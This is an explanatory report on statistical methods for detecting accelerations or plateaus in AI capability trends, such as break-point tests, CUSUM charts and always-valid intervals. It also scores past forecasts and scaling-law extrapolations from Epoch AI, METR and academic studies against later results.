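Evaluators can also choose more informative questions. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong et al., 2026) applies item-response theory to scaling experiments. When an AI model answers correctly, it gets harder questions next, so the test includes few questions that it would almost certainly get right or wrong. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports in *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) that the method needs as few as 50 questions to predict as accurately as older methods do with 10,000 or more.

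That claim is about fitting a curve through the scores of many AI models. With 50 answers and a 50% success rate, the standard error is 7 points, which is too large to detect a 2-point gain between two models. If the two models receive different questions, the evaluator also loses much of the benefit of pairing their answers.

### One line against two

To test whether a trend has changed speed, an analyst can compare a straight line with two lines that meet at a break:

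y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c afterwards, so a negative c means a slowdown. If the analyst chose τ before seeing the data, perhaps because a new training method came out then, they can test c like any other constant. With plenty of data, an estimate of c more than 1.96 standard errors from zero is significant at the 5% level.

Most analysts instead try many dates and keep the one that fits best. Random errors nearly always make a trend look bent somewhere, and the search finds that place. If the true trend is straight, the points are evenly spaced and the errors are independent, searching the middle 80% of the dates raises the chance of a false break from 5% to about 20%. Requiring c to be at least about 2.6 standard errors from zero brings that chance back to 5%.

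Simulation gives a threshold that suits the actual data:

1. Fit a single straight line and estimate the noise around it.
2. Generate thousands of artificial series from that line, with the same dates and the same amount of noise.
3. Search each series for its best break, exactly as in the real data.
4. Count how often the best break improves the fit at least as much as the real one did.

The share in step 4 is the p-value. If neighbouring errors in the real data are similar, the artificial errors should be too, since a run of lucky scores looks much like a change of slope. If the analyst kept only record-setting models in the real data, the simulation should apply the same filter.

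### Epoch AI's acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses a search of this kind. Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that set a record on the ECI, and tried 5,000 break dates. The best date was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase of 85% that Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

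Two lines fit better than one by both information criteria, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. Epoch AI converts the AIC gap of 5.2 into odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of a break. With only 17 points, AICc is the better criterion. Under the convention used for the earlier examples, it reduces the gap to 1.6 and the odds to about 2 to 1.

The published AIC values also allow a rough correction for the search for the break date. They imply that the break cut the squared misfit by about 42%, which puts c about 3.2 standard errors from zero. If Epoch AI had fixed the date in advance, the p-value would be about 0.7%. Allowing for the search raises it to roughly 4%, assuming evenly spaced points and independent errors. That is reasonable evidence of an acceleration, but much weaker than the uncorrected figure suggests.

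Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and two lines had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples. That 90% isn't the probability that the break is real, because the samples all come from the same 17 points. If those points happened to bend by chance, most of the samples would bend too.

The resampling does show how uncertain the size and date of the break are. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, just after that interval ends. But the two fitted lines have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused a jump, the fit would tend to place the break too early, so the date isn't strong evidence against them as the cause.

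Epoch AI didn't compare its broken line with a smooth curve, and it warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

### Later tests of the acceleration

The stronger evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which used forward validation. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each data series and scored them on the next six months of data. It then added one result to the fitting data and repeated the test until the data ran out.

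Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded that the growth rate was still uncertain.

Epoch AI also checked whether frequent releases alone could make progress look faster. It repeated the analysis with daily values, filling the gaps between records with straight lines, and reached the same broad conclusion.

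The three measures cover many of the same AI models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, so they don't independently confirm one another. Developers have trained models heavily on such tasks, whose answers software can check automatically. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That result is inconclusive because the measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and Epoch AI says the test had little power to detect a break.

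An update with data up to 1 September 2026 puts growth at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for the others. On Epoch AI's fitted lines, reasoning models were already almost 5 points ahead in mid-September 2024, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate, so part of what looked like faster growth was a one-time jump. But the slopes also differ, and the reasoning line has stayed nearly straight for almost two years.

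The question of whether a trend had jumped or steepened came up again in November. The 1.9-fold speed-up described earlier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, puts the slope at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that the publicly released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change of slope. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't test those models.

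The choice of data matters at least as much as the noise here. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only one of these analyses.

Anthropic had at least set a threshold in advance. Its safety policy has a criterion for progress that is twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, believes Anthropic has already met the criterion. The interval includes values above and below 2, so the benchmark trend alone doesn't establish whether it has.

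### A slowdown must meet the same standard

Someone who claims that progress has slowed also has to account for having chosen the break date by searching the data, test whether a one-time drop could explain the data instead, and report an interval for the new slope. One or two disappointing releases don't provide enough data for this.

On the ECI, recent record-setting models fall an average of about 1.2 points from the fitted line, and new records have come about every seven weeks. If growth halved from 14 points a year to 7 and records kept coming as often, an analyst who knew the date of the change would need about seven months of new results for an 80% chance of detecting the slowdown. Without knowing the date, they would need closer to nine. Both waits would be longer if records also became less frequent.

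Epoch AI publishes a simpler check, a 90% prediction interval for the next record. For early September 2026 the interval was 162 to 171, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166, close to the middle. In November, Globaia showed Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, near the top of an interval of about 164 to 174. A single result near either end of the interval is a reason to watch the next few releases, but it doesn't establish that the trend has sped up or slowed down.

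### No new record for 90 days

A forecaster can test for a plateau without fitting a curve by declaring one whenever 90 days pass without a new ECI record. Based on Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, a forecaster using this rule would have declared three plateaus between March 2023 and June 2026.

| Record holder | Gap before the next record | Date of the alarm | Next record |
|---|---|---|---|
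| GPT-4 | 352 days | 12 June 2023 | 262 days after the alarm |
| o1-mini | 96 days | 11 December 2024 | 6 days after the alarm |
| o1 | 98 days | 17 March 2025 | 8 days after the alarm |

A new record ended every gap, so the rule never identified a lasting plateau. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the 16 gaps averaged 49 days. If records arrived at random at that rate, 16% of gaps, or two or three out of 16, would last more than 90 days. Two did, so the second and third alarms are about what chance would produce. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 16 gaps to 5%, the forecaster would have to wait about 280 days after a record before calling a plateau.

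The 352-day gap would still have triggered that longer rule, and there is a good case that it was a real slowdown at the frontier. Claude 3 Opus ended the gap but beat GPT-4 by only 0.8 points. At Epoch AI's figure for early growth, 8.3 points a year, the record would have risen by about 8 points in that time.

But a table of records leaves out progress by developers who are catching up. In the data for Epoch AI's first analysis, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 less than eight months later. GPT-4 had also scored more than 7 points above GPT-3.5, so part of the wait for a new record may have been the time others needed to match an unusually large advance.

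The scores are too uncertain to show that the frontier stood still. In the September 2026 version of the index, the 90% interval is 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and 122 to 129 for Claude 3 Opus. If their errors were independent, the gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus could be between about −5 and 6 points. Even the longest gap in the table therefore fails an equivalence test with δ set at 5 points a year. A forecaster could reasonably have reported in 2023 that no released model had clearly beaten GPT-4, but would have been wrong to declare an end to progress, since the trend later became steeper.

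The rule is also sensitive to tiny revisions. The news site ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken the ECI record from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Epoch AI regularly recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks, and in its next table GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points. By September, Claude Fable 5 led again, by 0.8 points.

If GPT-5.5 Pro kept the record, the rule would have triggered a fourth alarm on 22 July. If Claude Fable 5 took the record on 9 June, only 84 days had passed by 1 September, so the rule would not have triggered an alarm. Both models have 90% intervals about 6 points wide, so noise alone could determine whether the forecaster announced a plateau.

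### Checking at every release

An analyst who reruns a test after every release will eventually get a false alarm. If each check used fresh data and had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 40% after 10 checks and 64% after 20. Checks on a growing data set overlap, so the chance rises more slowly, to about 19% after 10 checks and 25% after 20, but it still approaches 100% as the checks continue.

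If a forecaster knows the number of checks in advance, the simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among them. Ten checks at 0.5% each keep the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. But each check becomes much less sensitive, and the method doesn't work for a forecaster who plans to keep watching indefinitely.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls that wouldn't be significant individually. The forecaster first fits a trend line and leaves it unchanged. For each new release i, they calculate zᵢ, the distance below the line in standard errors, and update the sum:

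Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k)

CUSUM charts raise an alarm when the cumulative sum S passes a limit h. The allowance k, often 0.5, keeps ordinary noise from building up in S. S is set to zero whenever it would otherwise be negative, so good results from long ago can't offset a recent slowdown.

Suppose k is 0.5, h is 4 and seven releases fall short of the line by 0.2, 1.4, 0.8, 1.6, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.3 standard errors. The sums after each release are 0, 0.9, 1.2, 2.3, 2.7, 3.7 and 4.5, and the last triggers an alarm because it exceeds h. None of the seven shortfalls would be significant on its own in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

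If nothing has changed and the errors are independent, this chart gives a false alarm on average about once every 340 releases. If scores drop by one standard error relative to the line, the chart takes about eight releases to detect it. A rule that tests each release separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about 25. These figures hold only if the original line is correct. If its slope is slightly too steep, later models will drift below it even though the trend hasn't changed, so the forecaster has to allow for uncertainty in the line.

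An always-valid interval limits the total number of false alarms instead of their rate. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one time chosen in advance. An always-valid one has at least a 95% chance of containing it at every check, however many there are. For the average of n independent, normally distributed measurements with standard deviation σ, one version extends on each side by

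(σ/n) · √((n + r) · ln((n + r)/(0.05² · r)))

The analyst fixes the constant r in advance, and it determines when the interval is most efficient. With r = 10, the interval extends 0.73σ each way after 20 measurements, compared with 0.44σ for an ordinary interval. The analyst can look after every release and stop at any time, but needs more data to reach the same precision. The interval also works for an equivalence test, in which the analyst declares a plateau once the upper end of the interval for average growth falls below δ.

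### A checklist

1. State which measure has levelled off and in which sense: a full test, a finite ceiling, a lower slope or something else.
2. Fix δ, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the schedule of checks before looking at the new results.
3. Make sure the test can still show growth. Check for faulty questions, exhausted token budgets and a shortage of hard tasks.
4. Calculate the power. If growth of δ would usually go unnoticed, collect more data or report that the question is undecided.
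5. Compare AI models on the same questions, using paired differences, clustered standard errors and repeated runs where answers vary.
6. Calculate an interval for the growth rate and declare a plateau only if the upper end is below δ.
7. For a claimed change of slope, compare one line with two and correct for any search for the break date. Try a one-time jump and a smooth curve as well.
8. Repeat the analysis with all major releases instead of only the records, with other versions of the index and without the most influential models.
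9. When checking at every release, use a CUSUM chart or an always-valid interval.
10. Publish the forecast that follows from the plateau, together with the result that would prove it wrong, and score it on later releases.

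## How reliable extrapolations have been

A forecast can miss because the curve has the wrong shape, or because noise in the data shifted the constants of a curve with the right shape. An analyst can calculate the error from noise before making the forecast, but can only judge how large the error from a wrong shape tends to be by checking past forecasts against later results.

### How noise grows with distance

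Suppose the true trend is a plain power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and an analyst fits a line to n results. The typical gap between the line's forecast at x* and a new result measured there is

σ·√(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here σ is the residual scatter, or the typical distance of a result from the true line, the xᵢ are the positions of the results on the logarithmic axis, and x̄ is their average. The 1 accounts for noise in the new result, and 1/n accounts for uncertainty in the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty in the line's slope and is the only one that grows with distance from x̄.

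If five training runs each use ten times the compute of the one before, they sit at positions 1 to 5 on a log scale. Their average position is 3, and their squared distances from it sum to 10, which is the denominator. At 100 times the compute of the last run (position 7), the typical error is √(1 + 0.2 + 16/10), or about 1.7 times the scatter. At 10,000 times (position 9), it is √(1 + 0.2 + 36/10), or about 2.2 times the scatter, so the second hundredfold increase in compute makes the error only about 30% larger.

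The forecast interval is wider than these numbers imply, because the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same five runs. A 95% interval then extends 3.2 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. If the scatter is 2% of the loss, the interval is about 11% each way for a hundredfold increase in compute and 14% for a ten-thousandfold increase. Even the longer forecast is still useful, provided the line is straight.

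### Which measurements do the most harm

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, work out how an error in one measurement affects the forecast. A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values, and the weight of measurement i is

wᵢ = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

The last two terms under the root above come from summing the squared weights. The weights for the five runs follow.

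| Run | Weight, forecasting two decades ahead | Weight, forecasting four decades ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least compute) | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 (most compute) | 1.0 | 1.4 |

If the loss of the largest run is 5% too high, the forecast is 5% too high at two orders of magnitude beyond that run and 7% too high at four. The same error in the middle run raises both forecasts by only 1%. If the loss of the smallest run is too high, the line is too steep and the forecast is too low.

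Some measurement errors go in only one direction. Poor choices of training settings, such as the learning rate, can only raise a model's loss above the best achievable value. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to these choices. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes every size with the same modest effort will therefore tend to leave the smallest models furthest from their best, which makes the forecast for large models too optimistic.

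They tested the effect by fitting the usual law for model size and data to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, then predicting the loss at 268 million, eight times the largest size used for fitting. With four settings per size, no trend was visible. With 64, the trend was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated well. Their best law's prediction was off by about 0.0045 bits per character.

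Extrapolating much further was less successful. The law includes a floor, the value at which the curve levels off, which the formula for a straight line leaves out. Small models are too far above the floor to show where it is. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimated floors varied widely. A forecast far enough beyond the data approaches the estimated floor, so it is only as reliable as that estimate.

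Whether two designs share a fitted floor could even reverse the choice between them. The paper compared transformers that normalise their internal values before each processing step with transformers that normalise them afterwards. Normalising before was better at the sizes tested. When each design had its own fitted floor, normalising after appeared to overtake it at some larger size, but when both shared a floor, normalising before stayed ahead. The paper recommends normalising before because it was better where the curves are reliable and was much easier to tune.

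### Breaks beyond the data

None of this allows for a change of slope beyond the last run. In the earlier example of a power law that steepened at x = 1,000, an analyst with no data past the break mispredicted the error three orders of magnitude beyond it by a factor of 16. Noise of 2% in five well-spaced runs would have put the prediction off by about 4% at the same distance.

Whether a break shows any sign in earlier results depends on how sharp it is. In the smoothly broken power law, the factor (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−b₁·f) measures how far the error has departed from the old trend at scale x, where d is the position of the break. The table shows this departure for b₁ = 0.4.

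| Scale, as a share of the break's position | Error below the old trend, wide break (f = 1) | Error below the old trend, sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 21% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 24% | 2.7% |
| 150% | 31% | 15% |

With 2% noise, an analyst could notice the wide break well before reaching it, although a fitted line would hide part of the bend. The sharp break would barely show until the data had passed it. This explains why Caballero and colleagues could forecast performance on four-digit addition only with training sets well beyond the break at 415 examples.

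In their paper on unified scaling laws, which covers several inputs, Caballero and colleagues could extrapolate accurately past a break only if it was close enough to the region enclosed by the fitted points. If the position of a break depends on both model size and data, an experimenter may be able to get near it with less compute by training small models on a lot of data than by training large ones. But the experimenter has to suspect a break first, and there is no general value for "close enough" to use in advance.

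Extrapolations can stay accurate surprisingly far beyond the fitted data if no new break occurs. In one set of tests, Caballero's group extrapolated task performance to more than 100,000 times the largest scale used for fitting and reported accurate results. But someone forecasting that far can't know beforehand that no new break will occur.

### Loss in published model families

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) ran the most extensive early check in controlled experiments, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected the training records of 485 language models from more than 40 families, including GPT-3, OPT and Pythia, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family, they set aside the largest model, fitted the law to smaller ones, and compared the predicted loss with that model's actual loss near the end of training.

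The best extrapolations typically had an error of about 4%, while assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%. Repeating a training run with a different random starting point can change the loss by up to about 3.5%, which limits how accurate any forecast of a single run can be.

A 4% error in the loss is about as large as the effect of doubling the training data for a 400-million-parameter model in one of the studies Choshen and colleagues surveyed. But they found few published changes to training methods with effects smaller than 4%, so forecasts this accurate could still help developers choose between methods.

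Some forecasts were far worse when Choshen and colleagues saved effort by taking the constants for model size from another model family. For OLMo, this method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% using only a 1-billion-parameter model. For OPT's largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the error was 15% when they extrapolated from 30 billion, 25% from 13 billion and 37% from 8.7 billion. These errors grew much faster with distance than the straight-line formula predicts for noise, which suggests the borrowed constants were wrong for OPT.

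Adding a larger model to the fit sometimes made the forecast worse, because that model had trained unusually well or badly, and cross-validation didn't identify which model was causing the problem. Excluding losses from the first 10 billion tokens of training, when they are erratic, reduced the error for some families from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Choshen and colleagues recommend using at least five models, even if they have to be small. All of these model families are now old. Their developers had also published the results, so failed training runs are probably underrepresented.

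### From loss to task scores

Users care about what an AI model can do, and loss is only an indirect guide to that. A forecaster can predict the loss from compute and then the task score from the loss, but the errors of the two steps add up. The second step assumes a simple relation between loss and score, such as

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on a fixed body of text, y is the task score, and a, b and c are fitted constants.

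Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such a relation holds, using results from an earlier study that had trained many language models on different collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly along a simple curve on 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

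They also found that ordinary changes to the set-up could alter or reverse the result:

- **The text used to measure loss.** On CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection looked better than models trained on C4 when the loss came from C4 text. When it came from computer code, the order reversed.
- **The details of the test.** A second study used many of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies offered different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.
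- **The range of models.** BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Over the first study's wider range, a trend appeared.

The 39% figure measures how often the relation was simple, not how often a forecast succeeded. A task with a sudden jump can be predictable if some models are close enough to the jump, and a noisy task can still have a usable average trend. The sample is also small. If the 46 tasks were a random draw from all possible tasks, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 26% to 54%. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better methods might overcome some of the difficulties.

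Later work supports that expectation in part. Two of the three researchers also worked on the 2026 study of small models, which relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They found that models trained on the same text and with equal loss have similar abilities, even when those abilities are hard to predict. A developer can then use loss to choose between two designs without forecasting any task score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* that other researchers have found that task accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions. The 39% figure comes from models trained on different texts, so it doesn't contradict this.

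### Earlier models against later ones

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the relation between compute and benchmark scores holds as training methods change. They used thousands of open-weight models (which anyone can download) that developers had trained further after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid curve to scores against the logarithm of pretraining compute, placed so that 98% of the models scored below it. This boundary represents what a good developer can achieve with a given amount of compute.

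They preferred the 98% level to the highest score because a single result can be misleading. One model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. They didn't investigate why, but training on the test questions would produce such a gap.

To test the boundary, they divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and checked what share of the next period's models scored below it.

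| Benchmark | Skill | Estimated boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Check against the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 70% | Within 2 points of the intended 98% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Within 2 points |
| MuSR | Reasoning about stories | 54% | Within 2 points |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Too many models above the boundary in the earliest test |
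| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition problems | 54% | Too many models above the boundary, by more than on IFEval |

An error of 2 points is large relative to the target, because only 2% of models should exceed the boundary. If 4% do, twice as many models as intended are above the line. A flat boundary that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, and the sigmoid reduced this to 2.2. A more flexible curve had an error of 2.4, so its extra constants didn't help.

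The test also covered only about three months at a time, and Zhang and colleagues restricted it to amounts of compute that occurred in both periods. It therefore measured whether the relation drifted over time, not whether it held with more compute. In a longer check with about 2,400 additional models from April 2024 to March 2026, the old boundaries still lay above nearly all the best scores, except in mathematics.

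In a separate curve that included release dates, the attainable score of a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training such a model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 54% boundary for mathematics at 10²⁴ operations doesn't account for release dates, so it was probably far too low for the newest models. Someone who used it to predict when a 90% score would become possible would have expected to need far more compute, when better training was enough.

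### Scoring METR's trend

Frontier forecasts extend trends over time, and changes of this kind are part of what forecasters are trying to predict. The best-known forecast that later results can test is based on the 207-day doubling time of Kwa and colleagues. The table starts from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, projects it forward at three growth rates from their paper, and compares the projections with the horizons of two later AI models.

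| Doubling time | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (2019–2025 trend) | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 166 days (fast end of its 95% interval) | 6 hours | 15 hours |
| About 3 months (2024 only) | 17 hours | 85 hours |
| Measured or reported | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

The long-run trend's forecast was too low by about 1.3 doublings in February and 2 in September. Even the top of its interval was too low, because the interval allowed for uncertainty about the growth rate but assumed that the rate was constant. The short trend's forecast was too high by about half a doubling in February and one in September. It was more accurate than the long-run trend, although Kwa and colleagues had trusted it less.

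Measurement error could explain much of the February gap, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. The September gap is harder to explain that way, but METR had changed its tasks by then.

The forecast that AI models would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours) around mid-2029 can't be checked yet. A horizon of 40 hours is about two doublings short of that. Even reaching it as late as mid-2028 would require the doubling time to lengthen from the recently reported 3.6 months to more than ten months. Unless growth slows that sharply, this forecast will probably turn out too slow as well.

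### Forecasts that were too fast or too slow

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark scores in two steps. They extrapolated the trend in models' ratings from head-to-head comparisons, then used a fitted curve to convert ratings into scores. They forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, but the best score was 80.9%.

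Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because it left out recent gains from letting AI models compute for longer on each problem. It was 6 points too high, partly because of the test itself. OpenAI's audit later implied that a model that hadn't seen the solutions could score at most about 83.6%, which was below the forecast. The error is therefore weak evidence that Pimpale and colleagues overestimated the models.

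*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that AI agents would score 85% on the same benchmark by the middle of that year. The best score that summer was about 75%. The benchmark's ceiling doesn't explain this miss, because scores were still well below it. Kokotajlo and colleagues later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a development predicted to take a year would take about a year and a half.

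Forecasts based on judgement instead of a fitted curve have also erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that 8.6% was wrong, but both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI models later achieved on several benchmarks.

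### The claims of 2024 that scaling had stalled

Forecasts of a plateau should be judged the same way. In November 2024, several reports and commentators suggested that progress from larger AI models was running out, though they didn't all mean the same thing.

| Claim | Horizontal axis | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued | Pretraining compute | More pretraining brings little, but other methods may still work |
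| The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3 | Successive large pretrained models | Smaller steps between generations |
| The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns | Overall progress of language models | Slower growth at the frontier |

The broadest claim failed as a forecast about the frontier. On Epoch AI's fitted lines, the ECI rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 to December 2025 as it had before. On METR's measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 29 minutes in October 2024, and GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours is about 80 times as long. Measurement error and changes in the tasks can't plausibly explain an increase that large if capabilities had plateaued. The low ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' sigmoid also failed as a forecast.

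Rapid progress from reasoning models is compatible with Sutskever's claim and shouldn't be counted against it. The Reuters article that quoted him also described developers turning to methods that give AI models more time to work on a problem, and OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months earlier.

The public evidence on pretraining is mixed. On the ECI, models without reasoning training have improved less than half as fast as reasoning models, which fits the claim, but they haven't stopped improving. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because developers may have put less effort into models without reasoning training, and better data or later training could account for some of those models' gains.

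A power law has diminishing returns from the start, so "diminishing returns" is also a poor description of a stall. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes 29% of what is left, so each gain is 71% as large as the one before. After three more tenfold increases, the gain is 36% of its original size, although the law has held exactly. A developer who compared only the size of successive improvements could easily report that scaling had stopped working.

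A stall would mean that the newest model's loss was clearly above the forecast from smaller models. Given the accuracy Choshen and colleagues found, only a gap of more than a few percent would be convincing. Developers can run this test, but outsiders don't have the losses. Pretraining may have begun to fall short of its old trend in 2024, and the frontier's later growth can't settle whether it did.

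None of these claims, as stated, included a growth rate or a date. The forecasts from METR, Pimpale and colleagues, and *AI 2027* were easier to prove wrong because they contained numbers.

### What a short record can show

There are too few independent cases to conclude that forecasters are usually too cautious, or that trend lines beat experts. METR's long-run trend and the broad plateau claim were both too pessimistic about the same two years, when reasoning models were spreading, so their misses are closer to one surprise than two. Pimpale and colleagues and *AI 2027* were both too optimistic, but about the same benchmark.

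If six forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.5, the correction for related exam questions implies that they contain roughly as much information as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent forecasts.

Even when forecasts are independent, a small number of them is weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. Suppose a forecaster gives ten 80% intervals. If the forecaster is well calibrated, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer will contain the true result. If the forecaster is overconfident, and the intervals contain the true result only 60% of the time, there is a 17% chance that eight or more will contain it. Ten results are therefore too few to distinguish the two cases reliably, and most forecasters of frontier AI have far fewer than ten that anyone can score.

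The record is also distorted because people remember forecasts that were bold, widely read or spectacularly right. If 20 people each make an independent forecast with a 10% chance of being correct, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will be, and that person will look like an expert. Failed forecasts disappear from the record unless someone famous made them, in which case they may stay for years. This section includes *AI 2027* because many people read it and the plateau claims because they were prominent, so their results can't show how often forecasts in general succeed.

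Tests that apply one rule to all the available data avoid this selection. Choshen and colleagues held out the largest model of every family, and Zhang and colleagues tested each period's curve on the next. Epoch AI did the same with its eight curves and six-month forecasts. Their successive tests still overlap and cover only a few years, but whether a curve was included didn't depend on whether it turned out to be right.
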